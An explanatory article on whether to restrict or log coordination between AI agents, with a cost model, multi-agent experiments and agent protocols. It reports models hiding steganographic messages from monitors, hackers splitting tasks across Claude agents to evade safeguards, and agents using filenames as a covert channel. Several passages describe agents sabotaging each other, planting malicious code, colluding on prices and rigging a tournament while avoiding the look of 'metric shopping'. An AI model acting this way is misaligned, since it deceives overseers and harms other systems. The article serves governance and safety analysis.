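# Coordination between AI agents: whether to restrict it or record it

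## What coordination between AI agents is, and the two arguments about governing it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. AI agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another, with or without exchanging messages. Several agents at one company may divide up a programming job, and a shopper's agent may negotiate with a shop's agent. A company or a government can govern coordination in two broad ways. It can restrict coordination by isolating agents, closing the channels between them or banning certain exchanges. Or it can permit coordination and require a record, so that people can inspect, judge and interrupt what the agents do.

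Automated systems have dealt with one another for decades, in stock markets for example, but most followed known rules and were fairly predictable. Present-day AI agents are less predictable, according to an essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A user can give an agent a high-level goal and leave the plan to it, and the agent then interacts with online services, physical equipment and other agents for long periods without human involvement. The same input does not always produce the same output. Testing each agent alone therefore gives only limited information about how two of them will interact.

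### Terms

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a room in Lisbon for three nights at under €150 a night. One hotel it contacts has its own agent to answer enquiries, which offers a room at €165. The traveller's agent asks for a smaller room, the hotel's agent offers a room at €145, and the traveller's agent books it.

The two agents communicated, because each sent information that the other received and used. They also coordinated, because each changed its actions in response to the other's. Their messages went over a channel, which is any means of passing information between agents, whether or not anyone built it for that purpose. A booking interface, a shared folder and a public list of room rates are all channels. The two agents probably came from different makers. If they could deal with each other without a custom connection, they were interoperable. Interoperability usually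 depends on a protocol, a published set of message formats and rules that lets separately built systems communicate.

Agents can coordinate without communicating. The hotel's agent might read a rival hotel's public rates every morning and match them, and the rival's agent might do the same. Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that two decisions can also move together because of a common cause. Two hotels that rent the same pricing software may raise their rates on the same day, even if neither looks at the other's prices. Copies of one model may also cooperate because each expects the other to reach the same conclusion, which gives it a reason to choose the action that is best when both choose it.

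Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents or their owners at the expense of people it should serve or rules it should obey. Two hotels' agents collude against guests when they coordinate to keep rates high. A traveller's agent and a hotel's agent could also collude against the traveller if the first accepted a more expensive room in return for a commission. Economists call collusion explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they do not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will work for agents, whose communication may look nothing like human communication. They also apply the term to agents that are not rivals, such as two agents at one company that help each other past a safety check, whereas the usual definition concerns rivals who ought to be competing.

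The same survey distinguishes collusion from two other failures. In miscoordination, agents that share a goal fail to work together, and in conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an agreement that would suit both. The distinction matters for governance because fixing one failure can make another worse. Closing a communication channel between two agents may stop them from colluding, but it also stops them from warning each other that they are about to book the same room.

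### Forms of restriction and forms of transparency

A restriction is a rule or technical barrier that stops agents from exchanging certain information, or from interacting at all. The strictest technical barrier is isolation, in which each agent runs in its own environment with no intended route to any other. Under isolation, the traveller's agent could search web pages but could not question the hotel's agent.

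A list of approved contacts is a looser restriction. The traveller's agent may deal with certain hotels and nobody else. The list's weakness is that contacts can relay information. If the agent may talk to a booking site and the site may talk to every hotel, information can still pass between the agent and any hotel in two steps.

Fixed message formats limit what agents can say to each other, but not which agents can make contact. A hotel's agent might use messages with fields for the date, room type and price, and no space for free text. This prevents most persuasion and conspiracy, but it also prevents a guest's agent from asking about a cot or a late arrival. Agents can still hide a signal in the last two digits of a price such as €145.07.

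Another rule lets agents write freely as long as they use a language people can read. The worry behind it has some basis, since SIPRI mentions reported cases in which two AI systems developed their own language that people mostly couldn't understand. But readable text can conceal a second message, which is called steganography. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, in which one language model tried to pass a hidden message to another while an equally capable overseer watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and Mixtral 8x7B 16%, while GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. Nobody had trained the models in steganography, and they did better when sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to current rates. The trend is more informative,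 since the stronger models did better even though their overseers were stronger too. A program could reword every message without changing its meaning, which should destroy a code that depends on word choice, but watermarks, a closely related kind of hidden signal, have survived rewording surprisingly well.

Outright bans work differently from all of these, because they deter coordination through the threat of punishment rather than blocking it. A law might forbid the pricing agents of rival hotels to exchange future rates, or forbid agents in some sector to deal with outside agents at all. To enforce such a law, somebody has to be able to find out when agents break it, which usually requires records of some kind.

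A transparency regime permits coordination but requires that someone record it and that named parties be able to inspect it. The basic instrument is the interaction log, a record of which agent sent what to which other agent, when, and under whose authority. In the hotel case, the log would hold the offers, the replies and the traveller's authorisation of a booking at up to €150. A log that nobody reads until a complaint arrives helps to establish what happened, but it cannot stop the coordination while it is happening.

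Live monitoring adds a monitor, which is a person, program or AI model that reads agents' messages or actions and raises alarms. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that follow one agent at a time fail when someone has split a harmful task among several agents. Each agent's record looks innocent, so only a monitor that sees the exchanges between agents has a chance of recognising the harmful task.

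The other choice is who can read the log. A regulator with enough staff to read the logs it receives can compare companies and keep trade secrets confidential. Publication lets researchers, journalists and customers read them too, but with less privacy. Disclosure to rivals is harder to judge, because competing hotels need to share some information for their agents to connect, but a hotel that can see every discount its rival offers is well placed to enforce an agreement not to discount.

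Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, model disclosure on shipping, where ships broadcast their position, speed and ownership through an automatic identification system. For AI they want unique identifiers, registries of models and central reporting of incidents. A regulator could then learn which agents exist and what has gone wrong, but would not have a log of what the agents said to each other. A government could well adopt these measures without requiring such logs, or the reverse.

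### The argument for restriction

The case for restriction has three premises:

1. Groups of agents can cause harm that no single agent could cause.
2. Such harm can arrive faster than people can react to it.
3. Closing the channels between agents prevents it.

If all three hold, and the harm is large compared with the benefits of coordination, it makes sense to close the channels before anything goes wrong.

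The premise about joint harm is well supported. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used its model Claude for a cyber espionage campaign. According to Anderson, the group had Claude break the work into harmless-looking pieces, then passed these to other Claude agents. This got round safeguards that checked requests one by one. He concludes that many safety properties fail to "compose", meaning that a group of agents can lack a property that each member has. He also mentions a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents that each accept correction from people can resist it as a group.

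The espionage case is weaker evidence for closing channels than it looks, however, because people ran the campaign. If the agents had been unable to communicate, the hackers could have carried the pieces between them by hand, though more slowly. Agents can contribute to joint harm without communicating with one another, and in such cases a barrier between them only adds to the time and effort required.

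The usual example of the speed problem is the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged within about a quarter of an hour, partly because fast trading algorithms kept setting off further sales by one another. SIPRI puts the loss at about $1 trillion, though much of that value returned the same afternoon. Nobody could have read a log and intervened in time. A rule against private communication would not have helped either, because the algorithms were reacting to prices, not exchanging messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists a restriction that does fit the case, automatic circuit breakers, which briefly halt trading when prices move too sharply but leave the channels in place.

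The argument therefore depends heavily on its last premise, which the researcher Eric Drexler states most clearly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, cites his 2022 work for the view that collusion will be straightforward to avoid if developers restrict agents' communication channels, architectures, training data and objectives. That view concerns a narrower context than commerce between agents: safety schemes in which one AI system checks another, such as a model that looks for errors in a second model's work. These schemes fail at once if the two systems cooperate, and keeping them apart loses nothing because nobody wants them to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues respond that very few studies have examined how well such schemes withstand collusion, which leaves Drexler's claim open.

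David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the non-profit Evitable, accepts this side's premise about joint harm but wants different measures. In *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity*, Krueger (2026) discusses Moltbook, an online platform where AI agents post messages to one another. He warns that systems that seem safe in isolation may behave dangerously among other agents, and that developers cannot test for this properly because new ideas and trends keep arising in social settings. The platform would trouble him less if the systems were only talking, but he is alarmed that they can also act, by sending emails or spending money. He asks for systems with well-defined purposes, evidence that they suit those purposes, and published statistics on how people use them, which are a transparency measure.

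His main demand is for enforceable international limits on what AI systems can do, because, he argues, software for turning a chatbot into an agent is freely available and it will be hard to stop people from handing control to agents. Three weeks later, in *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced through control of the chips it depends on. Neither article proposes closing channels between agents. If anything, his doubt that anyone can hold back the spread of agents counts against restricting them one channel at a time.

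In a talk at Harvard, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that some years after AI reaches human level, computers will talk to each other in a language that people probably cannot understand, and their collective intelligence will rise very fast. His best-known remark about pulling the plug concerns systems that can improve themselves. In an ABC News interview reported by Fortune (2024), he said it would then be time to think seriously about "unplugging" them, and that somebody should keep a hand on the plug. Schmidt's worry about unreadable languages supports requiring agents to write in human language, but it does not apply to coordination that people can read, such as the hotel booking.

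### The argument for transparency

The opposing case also has three premises:

1. Coordination between agents is valuable.
2. Closed channels leak.
3. People can correct coordination that they have on record.

Restricting coordination therefore gives up its benefit, while some of the harm continues unobserved. Recording it keeps the benefit and gives people a way to reduce the harm.

The value of coordination depends on the task. Anthropic reports that simple groups of agents are already useful for problems that divide easily into parallel parts, and that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a clear request and getting back a clear result. They have trouble when they must treat each other as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

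Coordination can also prevent harm. SIPRI imagines agents running an experiment with dangerous pathogens and accidentally releasing them because the agents operating the equipment failed to coordinate on biosafety. Cutting the links between those agents would make the accident more likely. Hammond and colleagues likewise list constraints on communication as one reason agents hold different information and so fail to cooperate.

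Leakage is the share of harmful coordination that continues despite a restriction. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a September 2026 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, makes the point about leakage most forcefully. As quoted by The Indian Express, the paper argues that taking legitimate channels away from agents only encourages them to set up back-channels that nobody monitors, and that developers should instead provide "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels". The researchers believe developers can no longer choose between single agents and groups, only between groups that form by accident and groups designed with governance in mind.

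The paper limits this to "the current capability level". Its experiment gave the agents open channels, so the experiment alone cannot show what closing them would have done. A separate incident in July 2026 showed that isolation can fail, when agents that OpenAI had meant to work independently on a cybersecurity test used filenames in a software repository as a hidden message board. This single incident does not show how much leakage usually occurs or whether better engineering would reduce it. When coordination arises from a common cause, as with two hotels that rent the same pricing software, there is no channel to close, so restricting messages does not prevent it.

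Jeremiah Bohr is the writer most closely associated with the idea that recording coordination makes it possible to correct. He argues that present oversight often produces an illusion of control, because it applies tools made for human decisions to outcomes that emerge from interactions between machines. He criticizes the habit of explaining single outputs after the event, and proposes "coordination transparency", which combines interaction logs, live monitoring, points where people can intervene, and boundary conditions. The proposal does not depend on the claim that closed channels leak, so someone who thinks isolation works well could still want Bohr's logs wherever agents are allowed to interact.

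To correct an exchange between agents, people have to notice it among perhaps millions, understand it, have the power to stop or undo it, and act in time. Agents work so fast and in such volume that AI monitors will do most of the reading. Drexler's point about safety schemes applies here, because a monitor that colludes with the agents it reads is useless. Anderson recommends that the monitor always be a different model from the agents, ideally from a different family of models. A transparency regime therefore needs at least one firm restriction of its own, on coordination between monitors and the agents they read.

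He also warns that if developers use a monitor's findings to penalise agents in training, while collusion still earns high rewards, the agents come under pressure to collude more subtly or to hide it from the monitor. The record would then show less collusion than took place.

### A simple model of the choice

The disagreement is easier to follow with some algebra. Let B be the value of coordination and c the cost of recording it. Let p be the probability that coordination leads to some harm and H the size of that harm, so that pH is the expected harm if nobody restricts or records anything. Let d be the share of the harm that recording prevents, and r the leakage, the share that continues despite a restriction. Suppose that restriction forfeits the whole of B. The two policies are then worth:

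Recording: B − c − pH(1 − d)

Restriction: −pH × r

Recording is better when the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

B − c > pH(1 − d − r)

The left side is the value of coordination minus the cost of the records. On the right, 1 − d − r is the extra share of the harm that restriction prevents, since restriction prevents a share 1 − r and recording prevents a share d. Restriction is the better choice if that extra protection is worth more than the coordination it prevents.

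With invented numbers, let B = 100, c = 10 and pH = 200.

| d | r | B − c | pH(1 − d − r) | Value of recording | Value of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 90 | 80 | −10 | −20 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 90 | 140 | −50 | 0 |

In the upper row, recording prevents half the harm and restriction lets through a tenth of it, and recording comes out slightly ahead. In the lower row, recording is less effective and restriction prevents all the harm, so restriction comes out far ahead. With neither policy, the total would be 100 − 200 = −100, which is worse than either policy in both rows. The model leaves out whatever each agent produces by working alone, so the negative totals do not show that agents are not worth running. But if that solo work were worth less than 10, the best policy in the upper row would be to run no agents, which is closer to Krueger's position than to either of the other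 two.

With these values of B, c and pH, recording is better whenever d + r is above 0.55. Recording must therefore prevent more than 55% of the harm if the restriction leaks nothing, and more than 45% if it leaks a tenth. Each percentage point of leakage lowers this threshold by one point. Where pH is less than B − c, recording is better even if it prevents nothing. Where pH is 2,000, the 90 gained from coordination is small by comparison, and with a leakage of 0.1 recording must prevent more than 85.5% of the harm. So people who agree about the facts of a hotel booking can disagree about a pathogen laboratory without being inconsistent.

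The model handles irreversible harm badly. It treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 200,000 the same as a certain loss of 200, though a society may survive many losses of 200 but not one of 200,000. The term d also combines harm that a monitor prevents with harm that someone repairs later. If a log reveals that hotels overcharged their guests, a court can order refunds. Only prevention counts against the release of a pathogen, so d will be much lower there than an estimate based on price-fixing.

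The model also does not specify who receives B. When hotels' agents keep rates high, the hotels gain the extra profit at their guests' expense. A regulator should not count that profit as a benefit of coordination, but the hotels will, so a company choosing between the two policies may not pick the one that serves the public.

Logs can themselves cause harm. They hold customers' messages and commercial secrets that thieves might want, and rivals can enforce an agreement more easily when each can read the others' records. The value of c is therefore too low if it covers only storage and staff. The values of d and r can also change, because agents may get better at hiding messages from a monitor, which lowers d, or at getting around a barrier, which raises r.

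The largest omission is mixed policies, which make up most real policies. Suppose a fixed message format preserved 60 of the 100 units of value and leaked no more than isolation does in the upper row. It would be worth 60 − 20 = 40, well above either pure policy. Whether such a format exists has to be tested for each trade. Hotel booking looks like a good candidate, because most of what the agents need to say fits into a few fields, and open-ended research looks like a poor one.

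No one has measured all four of B, c, d and r in a single setting, so the evidence comes from separate cases. Evidence on B comes from tests of agents in groups and from the protocols that connect agents from different companies. Evidence on r comes from pricing agents that had no private channel and from agents that got around their isolation. Evidence on d comes from experiments with monitors and with open message boards. The record that US regulators require of every stock order gives an idea of c.

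## What agents gain by working together: Anthropic's 2026 tests

The value of coordination, B in the model above, is the difference between what agents achieve together and the best they could achieve without coordinating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published on 13 August, describes several experiments that provide evidence about the size of B. All the agents ran on Claude models, and agents in the same group generally used the same model.

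### The search for software flaws

People usually look for security flaws with AI by assigning each agent a separate piece of code. Anthropic compared this method with a swarm of 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

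The swarm, running on the model Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws over 27 million tokens, the fragments of text developers use to measure and price a model's work. Independent agents on the same model found 21 flaws over 6.5 million tokens. The swarm therefore found about three times as many flaws per million tokens (9.9 versus 3.2).

However, the independent agents were told to search only the core directories of each project, while the swarm could look anywhere, and about half of its finds lay outside those directories. If we count only the finds inside them, about 133, the swarm's rate falls to 4.9 per million tokens. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure. The remaining difference could be due to chance. If finds come at random, the independent agents could easily have made anywhere from 13 to 32 finds instead of 21, or 2.0 to 4.9 per million tokens. But the swarm's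 27 million tokens include those it used outside the core directories, so 4.9 is if anything too low.

The swarm's agents could talk to each other and choose where to look, and either might explain the extra finds. A third group that could choose where to look but couldn't talk would separate the two effects.

Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the independent agents found nine that the swarm's much larger search missed. The swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw, and they were still finding new ones at a roughly constant rate late in the run. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search. The model also mattered greatly, as a swarm running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

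Anderson expects coordination to help more in a real attack than in this test. Independent agents can find a flaw in one piece of code, but an attacker also benefits from taking many actions before defenders respond. One agent can tell another which kind of flaw to look for, which makes it easier to chain several weaknesses. Coordination would then increase B when defenders use it and H, the size of the harm, when attackers do.

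### When agents do not coordinate

In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Most of the requests were presumably repeats, so the ratio is a better measure of congestion than of lost work.

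Each agent had a reason to behave this way, because an agent that asks once a minute will rarely get through when the others ask constantly. A central forum might let the agents agree on rules, though Anthropic cautions that this depends on their instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. An operator could also cap the number of requests per agent, which would not require the agents to communicate.

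Contradictory instructions produced worse behaviour. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared machine, but assigned each a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One agent on Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that its rival's watchdog program would leave it alone.

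Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Agents on Mythos-class models often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater capability did not always make agents gentler.

In many of the truces, agents left notes in shared files that apologised for the sabotage, explained the conflicting instructions and asked a human to step in. A ban on messages would therefore have prevented these truces without removing the cause of the fight, which was that all three agents could alter the same program. Separate copies of the program would have prevented the fight, though a person would still have had to choose between the languages.

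In several runs on Mythos 5, the agents reached a settlement by holding a tournament to see which language performed best. The losers gave up their users' instructions and handed the program to the winner. The contest would have looked fair to anyone reading an interaction log that held only the messages, but the Rust agent had looked for a test that seemed neutral and would probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping".

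### Groups that talk and still fail

Anthropic also asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each swarm had a forum and a shared store of code. The company told some swarms simply to form teams, gave others a list of roles, and put others under a "CEO" agent that assigned tasks. The three arrangements made little difference, and all the games were bad. The games did not run at human speed, and players would have struggled to understand the controls.

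The models differed more in how their agents handled shared code. A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits a pull request, and the change takes effect when somebody merges it. In swarms of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 merged most of their changes while also working on files that other agents had written, though their games were still poor.

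Agents on the same model also tend to make the same choice, which loses much of the benefit of having many. When 30 agents started an early version of the game at once, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked another swarm to create something impressive, over half of the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, though they could have warned one another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray, the agents all betrayed at the same time. Similar behaviour also made it easy for agents to collude in a pricing game. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and come from different makers.

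Groups of agents can also fail to pool what their members know. In a hidden-profile test, the facts every member has favour the wrong option, while facts that only one member has point to the right one. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and then vote on such choices, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, 400 times for each model. A majority chose the right option about 85% of the time in groups running Mythos 5, and between 17% and 36% of the time in groups running the other models. Four agents voting by coin toss would reach a correct majority 31% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

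Human groups have the same difficulty. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, cited in *Consilience* (2026), a paper on managing discussions between agents, found that they discuss shared facts much more than unshared ones and so miss the right answer more often. Outside Anthropic, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found consistent failures of this kind in language models and built a set of 65 tasks to measure them (*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*).

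Telling agents to trust one another more might help them pool their facts, but it would also make them easier to deceive. In another Anthropic test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, accuracy held at about 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models.

### What talk and shared information are worth

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, measured the value of communication more directly, by running the same game with and without it. Two agents draw on a shared pool of materials to complete private projects. A project that needs three units of wood and two of stone might earn 50 points. In each of four rounds, the agents can send up to five messages each before buying materials at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, both earn nothing.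 Joint efficiency is the pair's reward as a share of the maximum possible.

| Agents' goals | Joint efficiency without messages | Joint efficiency with messages |
|---|---|---|
| In strong conflict | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| In mild conflict | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| Fully compatible | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Even agents with compatible goals gained from talking, because several plans would have suited both and they had to settle on the same one.

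The researchers then tested whether missing information explained the remaining gap. For one pair of models, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, they showed each agent both sets of project needs before the agents began talking. Across 120 games, joint efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, which closed just over a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. The share of rounds in which the agents asked for too much fell from 12.3% to 8.1%.

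However, the pair found the best possible plan no more often than before (50.0% of rounds, against 52.9%). With everything visible from the start, the agents settled on a plan early and were reluctant to revise it. The rate at which they repeated a poor allocation they could have improved rose from 23.1% to 46.7%. In a much smaller trial of 12 games, Yao and colleagues also revealed what each agent would earn, and the pair found the best plan in 64.6% of rounds.

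This was transparency between the agents, which differs from a transparency regime, but the experiment does suggest that an interaction log should include agents' actions as well as their messages. Agents often agreed on a division and then bought something else, which someone reading only the messages would have missed. An AI judge found a broken agreement in 41.7% of the rounds in which a pair asked for too much, and showing the agents each other's needs barely changed the overall rate of broken agreements. The study covered only pairs of agents and did not test the most capable models.

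### When a team costs more than it returns

Coordination also takes time and money. Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, ran 135 programming tasks three times each under six arrangements. In one, a single call to Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program. In another, a planner, a coder and a reviewer, all on the same model, divided the work and passed it on through a shared protocol. The team cost 3.22 times as much as the single call, took 3.24 times as long and solved no more tasks.

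The protocol accounted for little of this, adding 7.2 milliseconds per handoff. The expense came from the text that each agent had to read and write again. Both researchers belong to the Linux Foundation initiative that develops the protocol, but they published their raw data.

A team can recover some of the cost by giving part of the work to a cheaper model. Let m be the amount of text the team writes, as a multiple of what the single agent writes. Let s be the share of the team's text that the cheap model writes, and q its price as a fraction of the strong model's. If only written text costs money, the team costs m[(1 − s) + sq] times as much as the single agent, so it is cheaper when:

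s > (m − 1) / (m(1 − q))

The team of three wrote 2.95 times as much as the single agent (m = 2.95), and the cheap model, Claude Haiku 5.5, cost a fortieth as much per token (q = 0.025). The threshold at which the team would match the single agent's cost was therefore 1.95 / (2.95 × 0.975), so Haiku had to write 68% of the text. When Zettl and Gosmar moved the planner and the reviewer to Haiku, it wrote 74%. The mixed team still cost 1.27 times as much as the single agent because Haiku reasoned at greater length, which raised m to 4.10 and the threshold to about 78%. The mixed team's success rate was also 8.1 percentage points lower than the single agent's.

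The single agent succeeded in about 94% of its attempts, so a reviewer had little to catch. The researchers acknowledge that a reviewer might have more to do on a long or vaguely specified job.

The limit researchers set to equalise token use can also change the result. *PACE* (2026) reports a comparison by Tran and Kiela in which agents that debated a question did better than a single agent when both sides had only 100 tokens for reasoning, which cut both off before they had finished. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent did as well or slightly better.

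### Which tasks repay coordination

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of agents with single agents on six kinds of task. They gave both equal computing budgets and used models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one type of team, the members worked in isolation and an aggregator simply joined their results. In the others, members communicated through a coordinator, directly with one another, or both.

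Their results allow a rough estimate of B. The table shows each score as a percentage above or below the single agent's score. B is the best communicating team's score minus the score of the isolated team or the single agent, whichever is better.

| Task | Isolated team | Best communicating team | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57 | +81 | +24 |
| Web research | −35 | +9 | +9 |
| Office tasks | −11 | +6 | +6 |
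| Software repairs | −15 | −2 | −2 |
| Step-by-step planning | −70 | −39 | −39 |

On the sixth kind of task, command-line work, an isolated team scored 2% higher than the single agent, and a team with a coordinator scored 19% lower.

Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Most of the gain came from this division rather than communication, since the isolated team was already 57% ahead. The planning tasks came from the game Minecraft, where a single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and make the object in three steps. A team might assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check supplies that all of them could already see. The software tests used 20 problems per arrangement, so a 2% loss is indistinguishable from no difference.

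Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, single agents will pass that point on more kinds of work, which lowers B. But better models may also coordinate better, as Sonnet 5 did with shared code and Mythos 5 with shared facts, and that would raise B.

On this evidence, B is largest for work that splits into parallel parts and for agents that must share something scarce, such as the materials in the negotiation game. Agents that belong to different people will often have to share scarce things, and their owners cannot simply replace them with one agent. B is small for web research and office tasks, and probably for flaw searches confined to fixed directories. It is about zero before costs, and negative after them, for short programming jobs that one agent already does well. It is clearly negative for step-by-step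 planning, so a company loses nothing by using a single agent for that work.

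## Shared protocols that let different companies' agents connect

Two protocols have become the usual way to connect agents that belong to different companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Google developed A2A and then handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

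### One booking, from discovery to result

The traveller's agent from the Lisbon example might use both. It first needs the traveller's free dates from a calendar. A small program called an MCP server connects the calendar to any agent that uses it. The server offers tools the agent can run, resources it can read, and prompts, which are ready-made instructions. The agent doesn't need to know who made the calendar. It asks for the list of tools, chooses the one that finds free dates, sends the month and gets an answer in a fixed format.

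The agent then looks for a hotel. An agent that uses A2A publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that lists its skills and the address where it accepts requests. The traveller's agent finds a hotel's card in a directory, reads that the hotel's agent can quote and book rooms, and sends it the traveller's request as a task. The hotel's agent checks its reservation system, perhaps through an MCP server of its own, and offers a room at €165. The task stays open while the two agents exchange messages. It ends when the hotel's agent returns an artifact (A2A's term for a task's output), in this case a confirmed booking at €145.

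The hotel's agent never shows how it chose its prices. A2A lets agents work together without revealing their reasoning, memory or tools. This secrecy probably helps the protocol spread, since few hotels would connect their agents to outside agents if that meant exposing their pricing rules. However, a complete record of the A2A messages would contain the hotel's prices but not the reasons for them.

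### What a common standard saves

If 20 agents each need to use 50 tools, connecting every agent to every tool separately takes 20 × 50 = 1,000 connections, while a shared standard takes one adapter for each agent and each tool, or 20 + 50 = 70. For n agents and m tools, the totals are nm connections without a standard and n + m adapters with one. These totals are equal for two agents and two tools, and the gap widens as either group grows. Adding a 51st tool to the example takes 20 new connections without the standard and one adapter with it.

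A shared protocol also reduces the number of connections needed between agents. Linking every pair among 20 agents separately would take 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 connections, whereas a protocol like A2A needs only 20 adapters, one for each agent.

These figures count only the work of matching formats. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), both IBM employees, point out in *From Conversations to Commitments* that earlier standards for business messages did not remove the organisational work of connecting trading partners. The hotel and the traveller still have to agree whether €145 includes breakfast and when a confirmation becomes binding.

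Adoption is broad, at least by the number of integrations available. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) reports more than 1,000 community-built integrations for MCP, though this count does not measure how many people use them. Amazon's cloud service for running agents, AgentCore, supports MCP and stores A2A Agent Cards in its registry.

In March 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the UK's competition, financial, privacy and communications regulators, published a paper on AI agents. According to UK lawyers writing on Mondaq, the paper favours open protocols such as MCP and A2A because they make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. The paper is meant to start a debate and does not set policy.

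### Cheaper coordination, and a place to check it

A standard makes coordination easier, so agents will do more of it. In the model above, that raises both B, the value of coordination, and pH, the expected harm. The hotel's agent can now deal with thousands of travellers' agents, but a deceptive agent can also reach thousands of hotels.

However, a standard also lowers c, the cost of keeping records. A company logging 1,000 custom connections might have to interpret 1,000 formats, whereas one program can read every message in a common format. The standard could also require each agent to prove whom it works for before anyone replies to it. Whoever writes the standard decides whether to include such a rule, within the limits that competition law sets on rivals who write standards together.

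The check works only on agents that use the protocol. An agent can instead use a website as a person would, by reading and clicking on the page, and the site's owner may not notice that it is an agent. If identification and logging make the protocol slow or lead to refusals, more agents will use websites this way.

### What the protocols do not record

Kang and Diponegoro checked the specifications of five protocols for six functions that they think a group of agents needs to make decisions under proper control. These are rules for admitting and removing members, a structured way to argue, a voting procedure, a way to preserve minority views, set conditions for passing a decision to a person, and a log that lets someone reconstruct what happened.

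| Protocol | Purpose | Functions it partly covers |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Giving agents access to tools | Log |
| A2A | Delegating tasks between agents | Membership |
| Agent Communication Protocol | Structured negotiation | Membership, argument |
| Agent Network Protocol | Routing messages across networks | None |
| ERC-8004 | Recording agents' identity and reputation on a blockchain | Membership, log |

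None of the five fully covers any function. Voting, minority views and referral to a person are missing from all of them.

Some of these omissions matter less than others; two agents booking a hotel room, for example, don't need to vote. But any transparency regime needs a reliable log, and a regime that lets people interrupt agents needs a way to refer decisions to those people. The UK regulators' paper calls for both.

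A reliable log has to be tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can alter it unnoticed. A common method gives each entry a short fingerprint, or hash, computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recompute its hash and every later one, and the result will no longer match the copies that other people hold. MCP's tool calls produce structured replies that a company can save, but the protocol doesn't chain them together with hashes. A2A has an optional extension that attaches an identifier to a request so that engineers can trace it across systems, but it does not protect the record against changes. ERC-8004 offers this protection only because it uses a blockchain, which is already tamper-evident.

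The review covers what each specification contains, not what companies add to it. Amazon's AgentCore keeps an audit log and enforces rules on what each agent may do, so its customers can have records that A2A doesn't provide. The classification is also strict. MCP lets a server pause to ask the user a question, but Kang and Diponegoro don't count this as referral to a person, because MCP has no rule that sends a decision to somebody in authority when, for example, the agents' confidence is low.

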